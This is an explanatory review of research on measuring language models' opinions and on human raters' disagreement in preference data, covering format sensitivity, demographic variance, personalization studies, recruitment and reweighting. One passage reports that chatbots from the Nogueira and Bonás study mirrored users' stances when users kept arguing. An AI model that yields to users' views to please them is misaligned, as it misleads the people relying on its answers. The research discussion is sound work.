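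Of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, 10 pressed the models to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer, and the model that did so most often gave one about three-quarters of the time. Most of the other responses set out both sides. Röttger and colleagues argue that the side a model takes when forced to choose isn't good evidence of its opinions.

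Slight rewording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten versions of the question, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. Each model's position on the Political Compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

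Finally, they asked the same two models to write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The multiple-choice format seems to make these models more likely to agree, so a test with more left-wing statements than right-wing ones would make them look more left-wing than they are.

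Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied the format by reversing the order of the options or changing whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. In a study that used a single format, an effect of the format could therefore look like a cultural difference.

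Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to favour one side in each pair, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. This undermines the claim of a deep-seated bias, although a preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose could still matter to a user who demands a one-word answer.

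Khan and colleagues' test of nationality prompts is less convincing. They found that countries' answers were much closer to one another than to the answers of models told to represent them. But the human figures appear to be national averages, which tend to lie towards the middle of the scale, while a model picks one option. An individual Russian's answers, like a model's, might be further from the Russian average than the French average is.

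### How far the objection reaches

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a model's apparent position is noise. They put ten survey questions to 12 models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated them with the same wording, and asked them again in 30 wordings with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they calculated

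noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeats + variation across wordings) / variation between models

where each variation is a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of a model and a question, or 42%. Tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which combines the two value scales that Zhang and colleagues used. That is comparable to the distance between real countries.

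However, the signal in this ratio is the difference between models. If all 12 models had the same strong Western lean, the signal would be zero and the ratio enormous, even though the shared lean would be obvious. The 42% therefore casts doubt on claims that one model is more Western than another, but not on the claim that models in general lean Western. All ten models that answered enough questions for Nguyen and Ahmad to place them on the map, including the Chinese ones, fell in its self-expression half.

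Other checks also support the broad lean. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and different prompts and reached the same conclusions. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested stayed on the libertarian left in all ten wordings, though their positions within it shifted. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test because models lean the same way on different questionnaires, but accepts that its results describe positions on that test rather than political reasoning in general. This defence would be weak on its own, because questionnaires with the same format can share the same flaw. The individualist advice on personal dilemmas is better support because it didn't come from multiple-choice questions.

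Free text doesn't remove the difficulty, though. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) discussed contested topics with 13 chatbots. Most of the chatbots that seemed opinionated under direct questions mirrored the user once the user kept arguing. The median rate of mirroring rose from 50% under direct questions to 79% in debates. Röttger and colleagues recommend making claims about how a model behaves in particular uses, such as writing opinion pieces, rather than about what it believes. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

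### What the answers can reveal about raters

Raters may prefer a response that doesn't match their own opinions. Someone who opposes abortion, for example, may prefer a response that sets out both sides to one that agrees with her. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, people in every country chose the model's default response more often than chance, although many of them did not share the values it leaned toward. Even if raters shaped a model's survey answers, those answers can't show how the raters would rank two responses.

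It is hard to tell whether raters passed their own opinions on to the models. Santurkar and colleagues found that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the workers OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. But they warn against inferring the makeup of the rater pool from this, because OpenAI hadn't published who rated its commercial models. People over 65 were also a poor match for all nine models, including base models that had never been trained on human ratings, so a lack of older raters can't be the whole explanation.

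The Anthropic model raises a similar problem. Its raters were mostly North Americans and its training text was mostly in English, so either could explain why its answers resembled American ones. Anthropic had also trained it on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the US. Durmus and colleagues checked whether more training on human feedback changed whose opinions the model matched, and were surprised to find no strong effect. This suggests the raters weren't the main cause, but the researchers mention the check only briefly and give no figures.

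*Value Drifts* (2025) separates two stages of tuning: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and preference optimisation, which uses raters' choices. The first stage largely determined the values that models expressed, and the second hardly changed them with popular preference datasets. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets expressed similar values, so choosing between them taught the model little about values. Preference optimisation did shift the model's values when the responses differed more. Zhang and colleagues' training experiment is consistent with this. When the contrast is low, the people who write example responses may matter more than the people who rank responses, although companies' private datasets may contain more contrast than the public ones.

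Training data can also change a model's opinions with no raters involved. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, researchers trained versions of a model on left-leaning material about either the economy or music. Both versions then gave substantially different answers on gun policy, family and sexual harassment. A developer who chose example responses for their quality could therefore accidentally give a chatbot a political lean.

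To isolate the raters' influence, researchers would have to train the same base model several times with the same prompts, responses and guidelines, changing only who ranked the responses. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't isolate that influence, because tuning introduces the example responses, the guidelines and the raters' rankings together.

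## How much of the disagreement do demographic traits explain?

Demographic traits help very little in predicting what one person will choose. In both HUMAINE and PRISM, knowing a rater's traits improved such predictions little or not at all. Groups can still differ enough on average to have opposite rankings. The rest of the disagreement comes from differences between people in the same group and from people who would choose differently on another day. Most datasets contain too few choices per person to separate these two sources.

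### Opposite majorities with 1% of the variance

Suppose two groups of equal size compare responses A and B. In one group 55% prefer A, and in the other 45% do, so the groups have opposite majorities. To work out how much group membership explains, count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. Half of all the raters choose A, so the variance of the choices is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05². The share that membership explains is

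0.05² / 0.25 = 0.01, or 1%

The other 99% is variation among people in the same group. When the groups are equal in size and the overall vote is evenly split, the share explained by group membership is the square of the gap between the groups.

| Share choosing A in each group | Variance explained by group | Correct guesses from group alone |
|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 0.16% | 52% |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 55% |
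| 60% and 40% | 4% | 60% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 70% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 90% |

Even gaps between groups that look large explain only a modest share of the disagreement. In the "lynching tree" conversation from DICES, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the response unsafe, but ethnicity explains only about 11% of the variance in those 48 people's verdicts.

The share is even smaller when one group is small. If a group making up 5% of raters chooses A only 20% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 55% of the time, group membership explains about 2% of the variance. The minority chooses B 80% of the time, but it has too few members to account for much of the total variance.

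A figure of 1% therefore doesn't mean that groups want the same thing. It is also a mistake, known as the ecological fallacy, to assume that a group's average describes each of its members. A developer who gave everyone in the first group response A would disappoint 45% of them.

The 1% figure also depends on what it is a percentage of. If everyone in the first group has a 55% chance of choosing A each time they are asked, and everyone in the second group has a 45% chance, group membership accounts for all of the lasting differences between people, because members of the same group differ only by chance in each answer. If instead 55% of the first group always choose A and 45% always choose B, with the shares reversed in the second group, membership accounts for just 1% of the lasting differences. As with the 60–40 split in the Bradley–Terry example, asking each person once can't distinguish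 the two cases.

### What Prolific's 1% measures

Prolific reports in its June 2026 update on HUMAINE that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, but the more detailed results tie this figure to how much raters write in their optional comments, which Prolific treats as a measure of engagement. Raters who write very different amounts may well prefer the same chatbot.

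Separately, Prolific studied judging style by sorting about 49,000 decisive votes according to how closely raters' answers on HUMAINE's four qualities matched their choice of overall winner. In 42% of the votes, nearly all the answers favored the same chatbot. In 41%, the winner was ahead on some qualities and tied on others. In the remaining 17%, the rater preferred the losing chatbot on at least one quality.

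Demographic traits were almost unrelated to these styles. Prolific reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Squaring V gives a rough equivalent of variance explained, about a quarter of 1%, so the result for style is even weaker than the headline figure.

Neither result is about which chatbot wins, though Prolific later uses the 1% to explain why a person's age or country doesn't predict their vote. That conclusion is probably right, since adding raters' profiles to Prolific's models didn't improve their predictions of the winner. But the 1% is not an estimate of how much demographic traits explain people's votes.

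How people judge responses seems to be partly a matter of personal style. Among the 9,681 raters with at least two comparisons, those who had judged in a particular way once were on average 2.7 times as likely to do so again as would be expected by chance. Some of this consistency may come from how raters fill in forms, since a rater who clicks the same chatbot on every question will always appear to find it better in every respect.

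Prolific also reports that a chatbot's share of wins varies by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles, far more than between demographic groups. The comparison is skewed towards styles because Prolific works out a rater's style from the vote itself, while traits such as age are known before the vote. Prolific acknowledges this and is now giving past participants psychological questionnaires to see whether anything known beforehand predicts how they judge.

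### Why predictions stall at 66%

Prolific tried to use the text of the conversations to predict which chatbot each person would pick. Models that used length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from a language model were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Models that used a numerical summary of what each conversation was about were right only 59% of the time.

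Further attempts barely changed the result. Having a language model read both conversations and pick a winner, in some versions with the rater's past reasons as a guide, changed accuracy by about a point. Sorting raters into hidden types didn't help. Prolific also had a language model explain people's choices and turned the explanations into new features, such as whether a response commits to a recommendation. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model had been told which conversation won. When it scored the conversations on these features without that information, predictions got 1.4 points worse.

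In another analysis, a single overall impression accounts for 65% of the variation in raters' five answers. Prolific sees this as support for the limit and thinks the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence. However, the two percentages could match without being related, because the 65% measures how closely a rater's answers go together, while the 66% is a rate of correct guesses, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

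Prolific also concludes that people mostly agree on which response is better when they pick a winner. The prediction results support this only weakly, because HUMAINE participants hold their own conversations and don't judge the same pair of responses. Suppose every rater had a 66% chance of choosing the better response in every pair. A model that always predicted the better response would be right 66% of the time, but two raters judging the same pair would agree only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²).

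Whether a rater will pick a winner or call a tie is easier to predict than which response they will prefer. Given one tie and one decisive vote, Prolific's model correctly identified which was which 56% of the time without the rater's voting history and 65% to 70% of the time with it. Some of the differences between raters in such data therefore reflect how readily they pick a winner rather than which response they like.

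### People who would choose differently next time

The other 34% of choices could reflect tastes that Prolific's models can't detect, or people might choose differently if asked again. Prolific hasn't yet run the repeat study that would distinguish these explanations.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small retest in which people preferred the same response 68% of the time, which gives an idea of how much the second explanation could matter. If we treat each answer as a choice between two responses, we can calculate the highest accuracy any prediction could reach, even with complete knowledge of each person's tastes.

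- If people were equally unsure in every comparison, they would have to favour one response with 80% probability, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A perfect model would always name the favoured response and be right 80% of the time.
- If people had a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin in the rest, their answers would also match 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). A perfect model would be right only 68% of the time.

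The limit would therefore be between 68% and 80%, so a model that reaches 66% may have less room for improvement than it seems. This range is an illustration rather than an estimate for HUMAINE, since the retest used different chatbots and only ten people. HUMAINE participants might also be more consistent because they judge whole conversations.

The same retest figure suggests how to correct a result like 1% for people's inconsistency. If the overall vote is even and people repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time, 64% of the variance in single choices comes from people changing their answers, and at most 36% is lasting. A trait that explains 1% of the variance in single choices would then explain about 3% of the lasting variance (1/36). It would explain somewhat more of the lasting disagreement between people, since part of the 36% comes from responses that nearly everyone prefers. Demographic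 traits therefore explain more than the uncorrected results suggest, but still only a small share.

A person can have a preference and still change their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on, even though two of that person's answers would match only 62.5% of the time. They contrast this with *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion but reply because someone asked. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on some political issues, people asked the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers.

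Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. For weak preferences, they recommend interpreting the answers with caution and improving how the question is asked. The two overlap in practice, and they distinguish them mainly by whether the material gives anyone a reason to prefer one response. A stock greeting doesn't, but a neutral answer about a political dispute might.

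Inconsistent answers don't always cancel out in a large pool. Suppose 80 raters score a harmless prompt at 10 out of 100 for harm and 20 raters answer at random, averaging 50. The overall average is 18, but it would be 10 without the random answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from the 100-person dataset of harm scores, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average scores shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

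Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%. The shift in average scores is harder to explain by chance. But inconsistent raters may have different opinions from the rest, so removing them could remove a point of view as well as noise.

How consistently people answer also depends on the question, so no single correction for inconsistency will suit every set of prompts. In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, people departed from their own usual choice 6% of the time in the easiest cases and 20% in the hardest. By the same arithmetic, the lasting share of the variance would be about 77% for the easiest cases and 36% for the hardest.

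### Tuning a chatbot to one person

If lasting individual tastes matter, a person should prefer a chatbot trained on their own ratings to one trained on everybody's. Kirk and colleagues tested this in PRISM-X. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four chatbots, all using Meta's Llama models, without knowing which was which.

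The first was the ordinary small Llama chatbot. The second was the same model tuned on the combined ratings of all PRISM participants. The third was tuned on the same ratings but also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it could use to adapt its responses. The fourth had no extra training, but its instructions included a written description of the participant.

| Chatbot | Picked after one response | Rating compared with ordinary Llama | Weekly price people would pay, compared with ordinary Llama |
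|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from tuning on pooled preferences. Adding the individual code raised ratings by a further 1.5 points out of 100, a statistically significant increase. In participants' rankings, however, the individually tuned chatbot beat the pooled one only 51% of the time (49% to 53%), which is indistinguishable from a tie.

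This doesn't show that people in 52 countries have nearly the same tastes. Each person had rated responses in only about six conversations, two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues also point out that prompts reveal something about the people who write them, so a chatbot trained on pooled ratings can learn to respond differently to different people without knowing who they are. For example, if devout participants ask about prayer and like reverent responses, the chatbot can learn to answer questions about prayer reverently.

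They also asked participants whether the instructions they had written for an ideal chatbot in 2023 still reflected what they wanted. Although their use of chatbots had grown enormously, 92% said yes. That figure probably overstates how stable their preferences were, because participants were looking at their own words and could seem consistent simply by agreeing. When given the chance to edit the instructions, 47% did, mostly in small ways. People can also keep the same principles while changing their minds about particular responses.

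### Prompts built from demographics

Kirk and colleagues randomly gave participants one of two versions of the chatbot with a written description. One version's description covered only demographic traits, such as age, gender and employment, while the other added a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations. The demographic version averaged a rating of 52 and the fuller one 59, but different people rated each version. When participants had to choose among the four chatbots, the type of description made no reliable difference. After one response, the odds of picking the demographic version were 1.07 times those of picking the fuller one (0.84 to 1.36).

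Response length also helps explain the poor result for both versions. They wrote the shortest responses, averaging 262 characters at first, compared with 306 for ordinary Llama and 355 for the tuned chatbots. An extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick a response by 1.57. After adjustment for length, participants no longer chose the described chatbots significantly less often than ordinary Llama.

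Even without the problem of length, this would be a poor test of whether demographic groups differ. Llama received a person's age and job and had to predict what such a person would like, so a failure could mean either that the groups don't differ or that Llama's assumptions about them are wrong.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic traits and their own account of their values and wishes. Given the same four conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. As a benchmark, participants' own scores and rankings had the same favourite 69% of the time. Kirk and colleagues compared the full order of the four chatbots using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. It was 0.57 between participants' own scores and rankings, and 0.22 between GPT-4o and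 participants. This means participants put about 79% of chatbot pairs in the same order in their scores and rankings, and GPT-4o matched them on about 61%.

The human benchmark comes from a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether people would have the same favourite a week later.

### Stable tastes that barely improve predictions

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied individual tastes using 29,347 of the original PRISM ratings, from 1,396 people. They measured 12 features of each response, including its length, use of lists, relevance to the prompt and refusal language. They compared responses only within the same conversation, so the person and the prompt stayed the same.

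Length had the strongest association with scores. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, controlling for its other features and the model that wrote it. People also differed in how much they rewarded length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, Chen and colleagues estimated an average weight on length of 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses.

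These differences in taste for length appear to be lasting. The researchers simulated 100 datasets in which nobody had a stable taste for length, and none came close to a result as strong as the real one. However, a method with fewer assumptions couldn't rule out that there were no lasting differences, so the finding depends on the statistical model. For most features, the weight people gave also varied at least as much from one conversation to another by the same person as it did from person to person.

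Chen and colleagues then tested whether information about a person helped predict which of two responses that person would score higher. A pooled model given no personal information predicted 65.8% of pairs correctly, almost the same as Prolific's limit on a different dataset.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add the person's written feedback on other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
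| Add the person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add the person's stated priorities, such as creativity or safety | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographic traits and experience with chatbots | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a better pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

In 10,000 pairs, the best personal information would correct about 13 predictions, and the better pooled model would correct 111. Adding demographic traits and experience would instead make 55 correct predictions wrong. The model had to use data from about 1,200 people to learn how a large number of traits affect the weight on many features, and it probably picked up coincidences that didn't hold for new people. Age or country may still carry some information, but any real pattern was too weak to make up for these errors.

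People who asked for shorter responses in their written feedback on earlier conversations gave length less weight later. Their rankings of general priorities, such as factuality and helpfulness, didn't predict how much weight they gave it. If a developer wants to know how long someone likes responses to be, it seems better to ask about length than about values or age.

### Weak differences, or too little data?

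Differences in individual taste can be large and lasting yet seldom change which response a person prefers. For example, the two people whose weights on length are 0.40 and 0.06 differ nearly sevenfold, but both prefer the longer response when everything else is equal, so a pooled model that favours longer responses will often be right about both. Knowing their weights would mainly help to predict how far apart each of them scores two responses. Consistent with this, learning each person's own weights slightly improved predictions of their scores but not of which response they preferred.

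There is also very little data per person. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, and the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. To test whether this was evidence against stable tastes, they simulated people who did differ by the estimated amounts. For length, the correlation between halves was still only 0.044, because estimates from about three conversations per half were too noisy to show the real differences.

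We can use that 0.044 to estimate how much data would be enough. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's estimated weights that reflects real differences between them. With n conversations per person, it is

reliability = n / (n + k)

where k is the amount of noise in one conversation relative to the real differences. A reliability of 0.044 from 2.85 conversations (half the average of 5.7) makes k about 62. So it would take about 62 conversations per person for half the variation in estimated weights to be real, and about 250 for four-fifths. PRISM participants had at most seven, and only 2,386 of HUMAINE's 23,707 raters appear in Prolific's analysis of people with five or more comparisons. Regular users of a chatbot could reach 62 conversations within weeks, though few of them rate responses, and their tastes may change in the meantime.

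A shortage of data per person does much less to explain why demographic traits predict so little, because a developer can learn about a group by pooling data from all its members. HUMAINE has thousands of raters in each broad age band, so its finding that age and judging style are nearly unrelated is unlikely to result from a small sample. More conversations per person would show more about individuals, but they wouldn't make age any more informative about them.

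Demographic traits could matter more for aspects of responses that these studies didn't measure. HUMAINE's conversations are mostly everyday requests for information. PRISM has many more conversations about values and controversies, but none of the 12 features Chen and colleagues measured captures which side a response takes. Their test could detect that older people dislike long responses, for instance, but it couldn't directly detect that conservatives and liberals prefer different answers about abortion.

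## How far does the ranking depend on who was recruited?

Who is recruited can change which chatbot ranks first, especially when the pool of raters is small or comes from one group. Developers and researchers have relied on very different raters, from a few dozen contractors to crowdworkers and visitors to public leaderboards. Some of the resulting differences in ranking are due to chance and shrink as more people take part. Others arise because some people are missing from the pool, or because someone has to decide whose preferences should count.

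### Who the raters have been

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the work of about 40 contractors, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Judging by the published percentages, four were Filipino, four were Bangladeshi, three were American, and seven other countries had one person each. The raters for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more often White and American.

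To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The reward model's training data covered 33,207 prompts, or about 830 per contractor if they shared the work evenly. A contractor ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields up to 36 comparisons. One person's rankings were therefore often the only training data for a prompt, although contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

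The instructions mattered too. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they judged training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same 40 people could have ranked the training responses differently under the evaluation instructions.

Anthropic's raters from the same year were quite different. All of them lived in the US and 68% were White, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which reviewed what five companies had published about their raters.

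| Pool | Age | Location or nationality | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors (19 surveyed) | 74% under 35, none 65 or over | mostly Filipino, Bangladeshi and American | 89% with a degree |
| Anthropic's early raters | about 80% aged 45 or under | all in the US | over 70% with a degree |
| Users of Scale AI's leaderboard | 58% aged 18 to 34, 7% aged 55 or over | 32% in Asia, 25% in North America, 20% in Europe | 89% with a degree |
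| HUMAINE participants | similar numbers recruited in three age bands | UK and US | not used in recruitment |

Companies have since disclosed much less. For Llama 2, Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons but not how many people made them or who they were. In its documentation for Claude 4, Anthropic mentions several platforms that manage its data workers. Chalkidis found no information about raters in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. His review ends in September 2025, but a year later Lambert remarked that laboratories still guard their preference data, which suggests that little has changed. Meta did, however, publish the raters' traits for the research dataset Community Alignment.

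Researchers outside the large laboratories often recruit through Prolific, as PRISM and HUMAINE did. Prolific lets them set quotas for traits such as age and ethnicity, whereas a public leaderboard takes anyone who volunteers. Petrova and colleagues, who work at Prolific, criticise Arena for relying on anonymous, self-selected participants.

The third row of the table comes from Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard built from comparisons on the company's chat application. Each user can have only one account, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons made 95% of all comparisons, so a few enthusiasts don't dominate the result. But the pool is young, so it would probably favour a chatbot like Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked much higher among younger people than older ones in HUMAINE.

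### Letting a few people choose for everyone

Ideally, researchers would train a separate chatbot on each group's feedback and see how well it served everyone else. Kirk and colleagues approximated this by letting samples of PRISM participants choose among the 21 existing models. The US experiment worked as follows.

1. Draw 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the US sample. In three other versions, draw 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over.
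2. Average each person's scores for each model's first responses, then average across the people drawn.
3. Give everyone the model with the highest average.
4. Measure how highly the whole US sample scored that model. Do the same for people who aren't men, people who aren't White and people under 45.
5. Repeat with new draws to see how much the outcome varies.

Another version of the ranking used choices instead of scores, so a model did well if people often put it first when they saw it.

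In smaller samples, the model with the highest average was more often one that the population scored lower than another model. One reason is that nobody saw all 21 models. In random samples from PRISM, about 63 people in a sample of 100 had scored any given model, compared with about six in a sample of 10. If people's scores for a model have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of its average is about 3 points with 63 people and 10 points with six. With a standard error of 10 points on each of 21 averages, a mediocre model can easily have the highest one.

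When a sample came from a single group, the model it picked tended to suit people outside that group less well. Men-only samples picked worse models for the US population than mixed samples of the same size did. The mixed samples were at least as likely as the men-only ones to pick a model that reached any given average score.

White-only samples appeared to serve the US population as a whole *better* than mixed samples of 100 did, but they left people who weren't White worse off. An invented example with two models shows how this can happen.

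| | White people (70%) | Everyone else (30%) | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for model M | 70 | 55 | 65.5 |
| Average score for model N | 64 | 65 | 64.3 |

White people clearly prefer M, so with the same 25-point spread in scores, a White-only sample of 100 would pick it about 90% of the time. In a mixed sample the gap is only 1.2 points, and M would be picked about 60% of the time. The average score across the whole population is 65.4 when White-only samples choose and 65.0 when mixed samples choose. For people who aren't White, the averages are 56 and 59.

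In this example, the minority does better under mixed samples only because those samples often give the wrong result. A mixed sample of 100,000 people would pick M almost every time. If something similar happened in PRISM, recruiting more people in the same proportions would have helped the average but not the minority.

### The 45% ceiling

Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the times they saw it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. They add that the 45% figure could only fall if people chose from all 21 models rather than up to four.

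This doesn't mean that 55% of Americans have a lasting preference for another model. The same person might choose differently for another prompt or on another day. A model can also beat every rival head to head without being most people's first choice. In PRISM as a whole, the top model won 71% of its contests on average. If its contests with three rivals were independent, it would beat all three 36% of the time (0.71³), so 45% is compatible with a clear winner.

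The experiment also favours larger samples. A draw of 100 from roughly 300 people covers over a quarter of them, and the scores of those drawn count both in picking the model and in measuring how well it serves the population. The results were similar in the UK and when the researchers estimated missing scores statistically, but neither check separates the groups' tastes from the topics they chose.

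### Why GPT models did worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena

Kirk and colleagues also compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. The two datasets shared 14 models. For every pair of models, they drew 80 comparisons from each dataset, ranked the models by the same method, and repeated this 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and small open models such as Zephyr 7B ranked significantly higher.

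PRISM's more varied participants may explain why its ranking differs from Arena's, but Kirk and colleagues also suggest two other explanations. Arena's visitors ask for more help with coding and other practical tasks, while most PRISM conversations concerned values or controversies. PRISM also paid people to complete a set number of conversations, so they may have judged responses with different aims from people who visit Arena out of interest.

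PRISM provides some direct evidence that changing the prompts can move Zephyr up the ranking without changing who is judging. Zephyr ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, although the same people took part in both.

Response length may be another cause. PRISM told its models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, which takes away the advantage of a model that gives good long answers. On Showdown, Scale AI found that a response 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the other response won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The Arena data also covered a longer period than PRISM's single month. Researchers would have to show both pools the same prompts and responses to isolate the effect of who was recruited.

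### Reweighting the raters

When a pool has the wrong proportions of each group, researchers can correct for this by post-stratification, which weights each group's ratings by its share of the population. Suppose group X makes up 60% of raters but 20% of the population, and group Y makes up the rest. If 60% of group X and 40% of group Y prefer response A to response B, then A is preferred by 52% of the raters but by 44% after weighting.

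Raw result: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% for A

Reweighted result: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44% for A

Each rater in X now has a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and each rater in Y has a weight of 0.8/0.4, or 2. This changes the winner from A to B. In a Bradley–Terry model, A's score falls from 0.08 above B's to 0.24 below it.

The correction equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the change in a group's share. Here that is 20 points × 0.4, or 8 points. If the groups were 5 points apart, the same change in share would move the result by 2 points.

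Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because it relies more on the group with fewer raters. With 100 raters, the standard error rises from 4.9 points to 6.3. An approximate 95% interval around 44% runs from 31% to 57%, so the developer can't be confident that B is ahead. With 1,000 raters, the interval narrows to between 40% and 48%.

### What weighting can't repair

Weighting can't represent a group if nobody from it took part. None of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey was 65 or over, so no weighting of their answers could represent that age group. An analyst could use people aged 55 to 64 as a substitute, but that assumes the two age groups have the same preferences, which can't be checked without the missing data. HUMAINE's oldest age band is 55 and over, so the same problem can arise within the band if few people in their eighties take part.

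Recruiting only English speakers excludes most people in many countries, and those it includes may not be typical of their countries. All PRISM participants were fluent in English, and only 18 lived in Asia. Weighting those 18 to match Asia's share of the world's population would make the ranking look global, but it would depend heavily on a few English speakers in Japan and South Korea.

Volunteers may also differ from other members of their own group. Suppose 40% of people over 65 prefer A, but 55% of those who do paid online tasks prefer it, perhaps because they are more used to chatbots. A study that recruited only from people who do these tasks would estimate support for A among over-65s at 55%, even if its sample had the right proportion of older people. Weighting by age would not correct this error, because it only changes how much each age group counts toward the overall result.

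Kirk and colleagues report that 84% of PRISM participants had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product, by late 2023. If that share was higher than in the wider population, matching the UK and US samples to the census wouldn't correct the difference. Researchers could also weight by experience with chatbots if they knew how common it was in each group, but they can't weight by a trait nobody has measured, such as patience with long responses. Since standard demographic traits explain so little of what individuals choose, the traits that matter may well be unmeasured.

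### Filters that remove raters for disagreeing

Selection continues after people sign up, because researchers often drop some of them as unreliable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes keeping only raters who agree closely with experts. OpenAI used a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement with its researchers when it chose contractors for InstructGPT. Anthropic's early project did not filter raters by agreement.

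Agreement with the majority is a risky test of rater quality when raters have different standards. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer brief responses and 20 prefer thorough ones, each rater applies their standard consistently, and the two standards conflict on 40% of comparisons. The 80 always match the majority, while the 20 match it 60% of the time and fall below a 75% cut-off. Removing the 20 raises the average agreement between two raters from about 87% to 100%, which makes the data look cleaner but excludes everyone who prefers thorough responses.

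The reference group matters as well. In the smaller DICES set, the crowd's majority agreed with Google's experts on only 66% of conversations, so a rater who always sided with the majority would also have failed a 75% cut-off.

For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues also excluded 19 of the 123 people who rated the smaller set, and mention those who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. The researchers inspected each flagged person's answers by hand and kept people whose answers didn't confirm the suspicion. This is much safer than an automatic cut-off, but it still exposes people with unusual views to more scrutiny.

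The published counts before and after the exclusions show who left.

| Group in the smaller DICES set | Recruited | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 (23%) |
| Women | 62 | 5 (8%) |
| Black raters | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| White raters | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| Asian raters | 26 | 5 (19%) |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0 |
| Multiracial raters | 16 | 3 (19%) |

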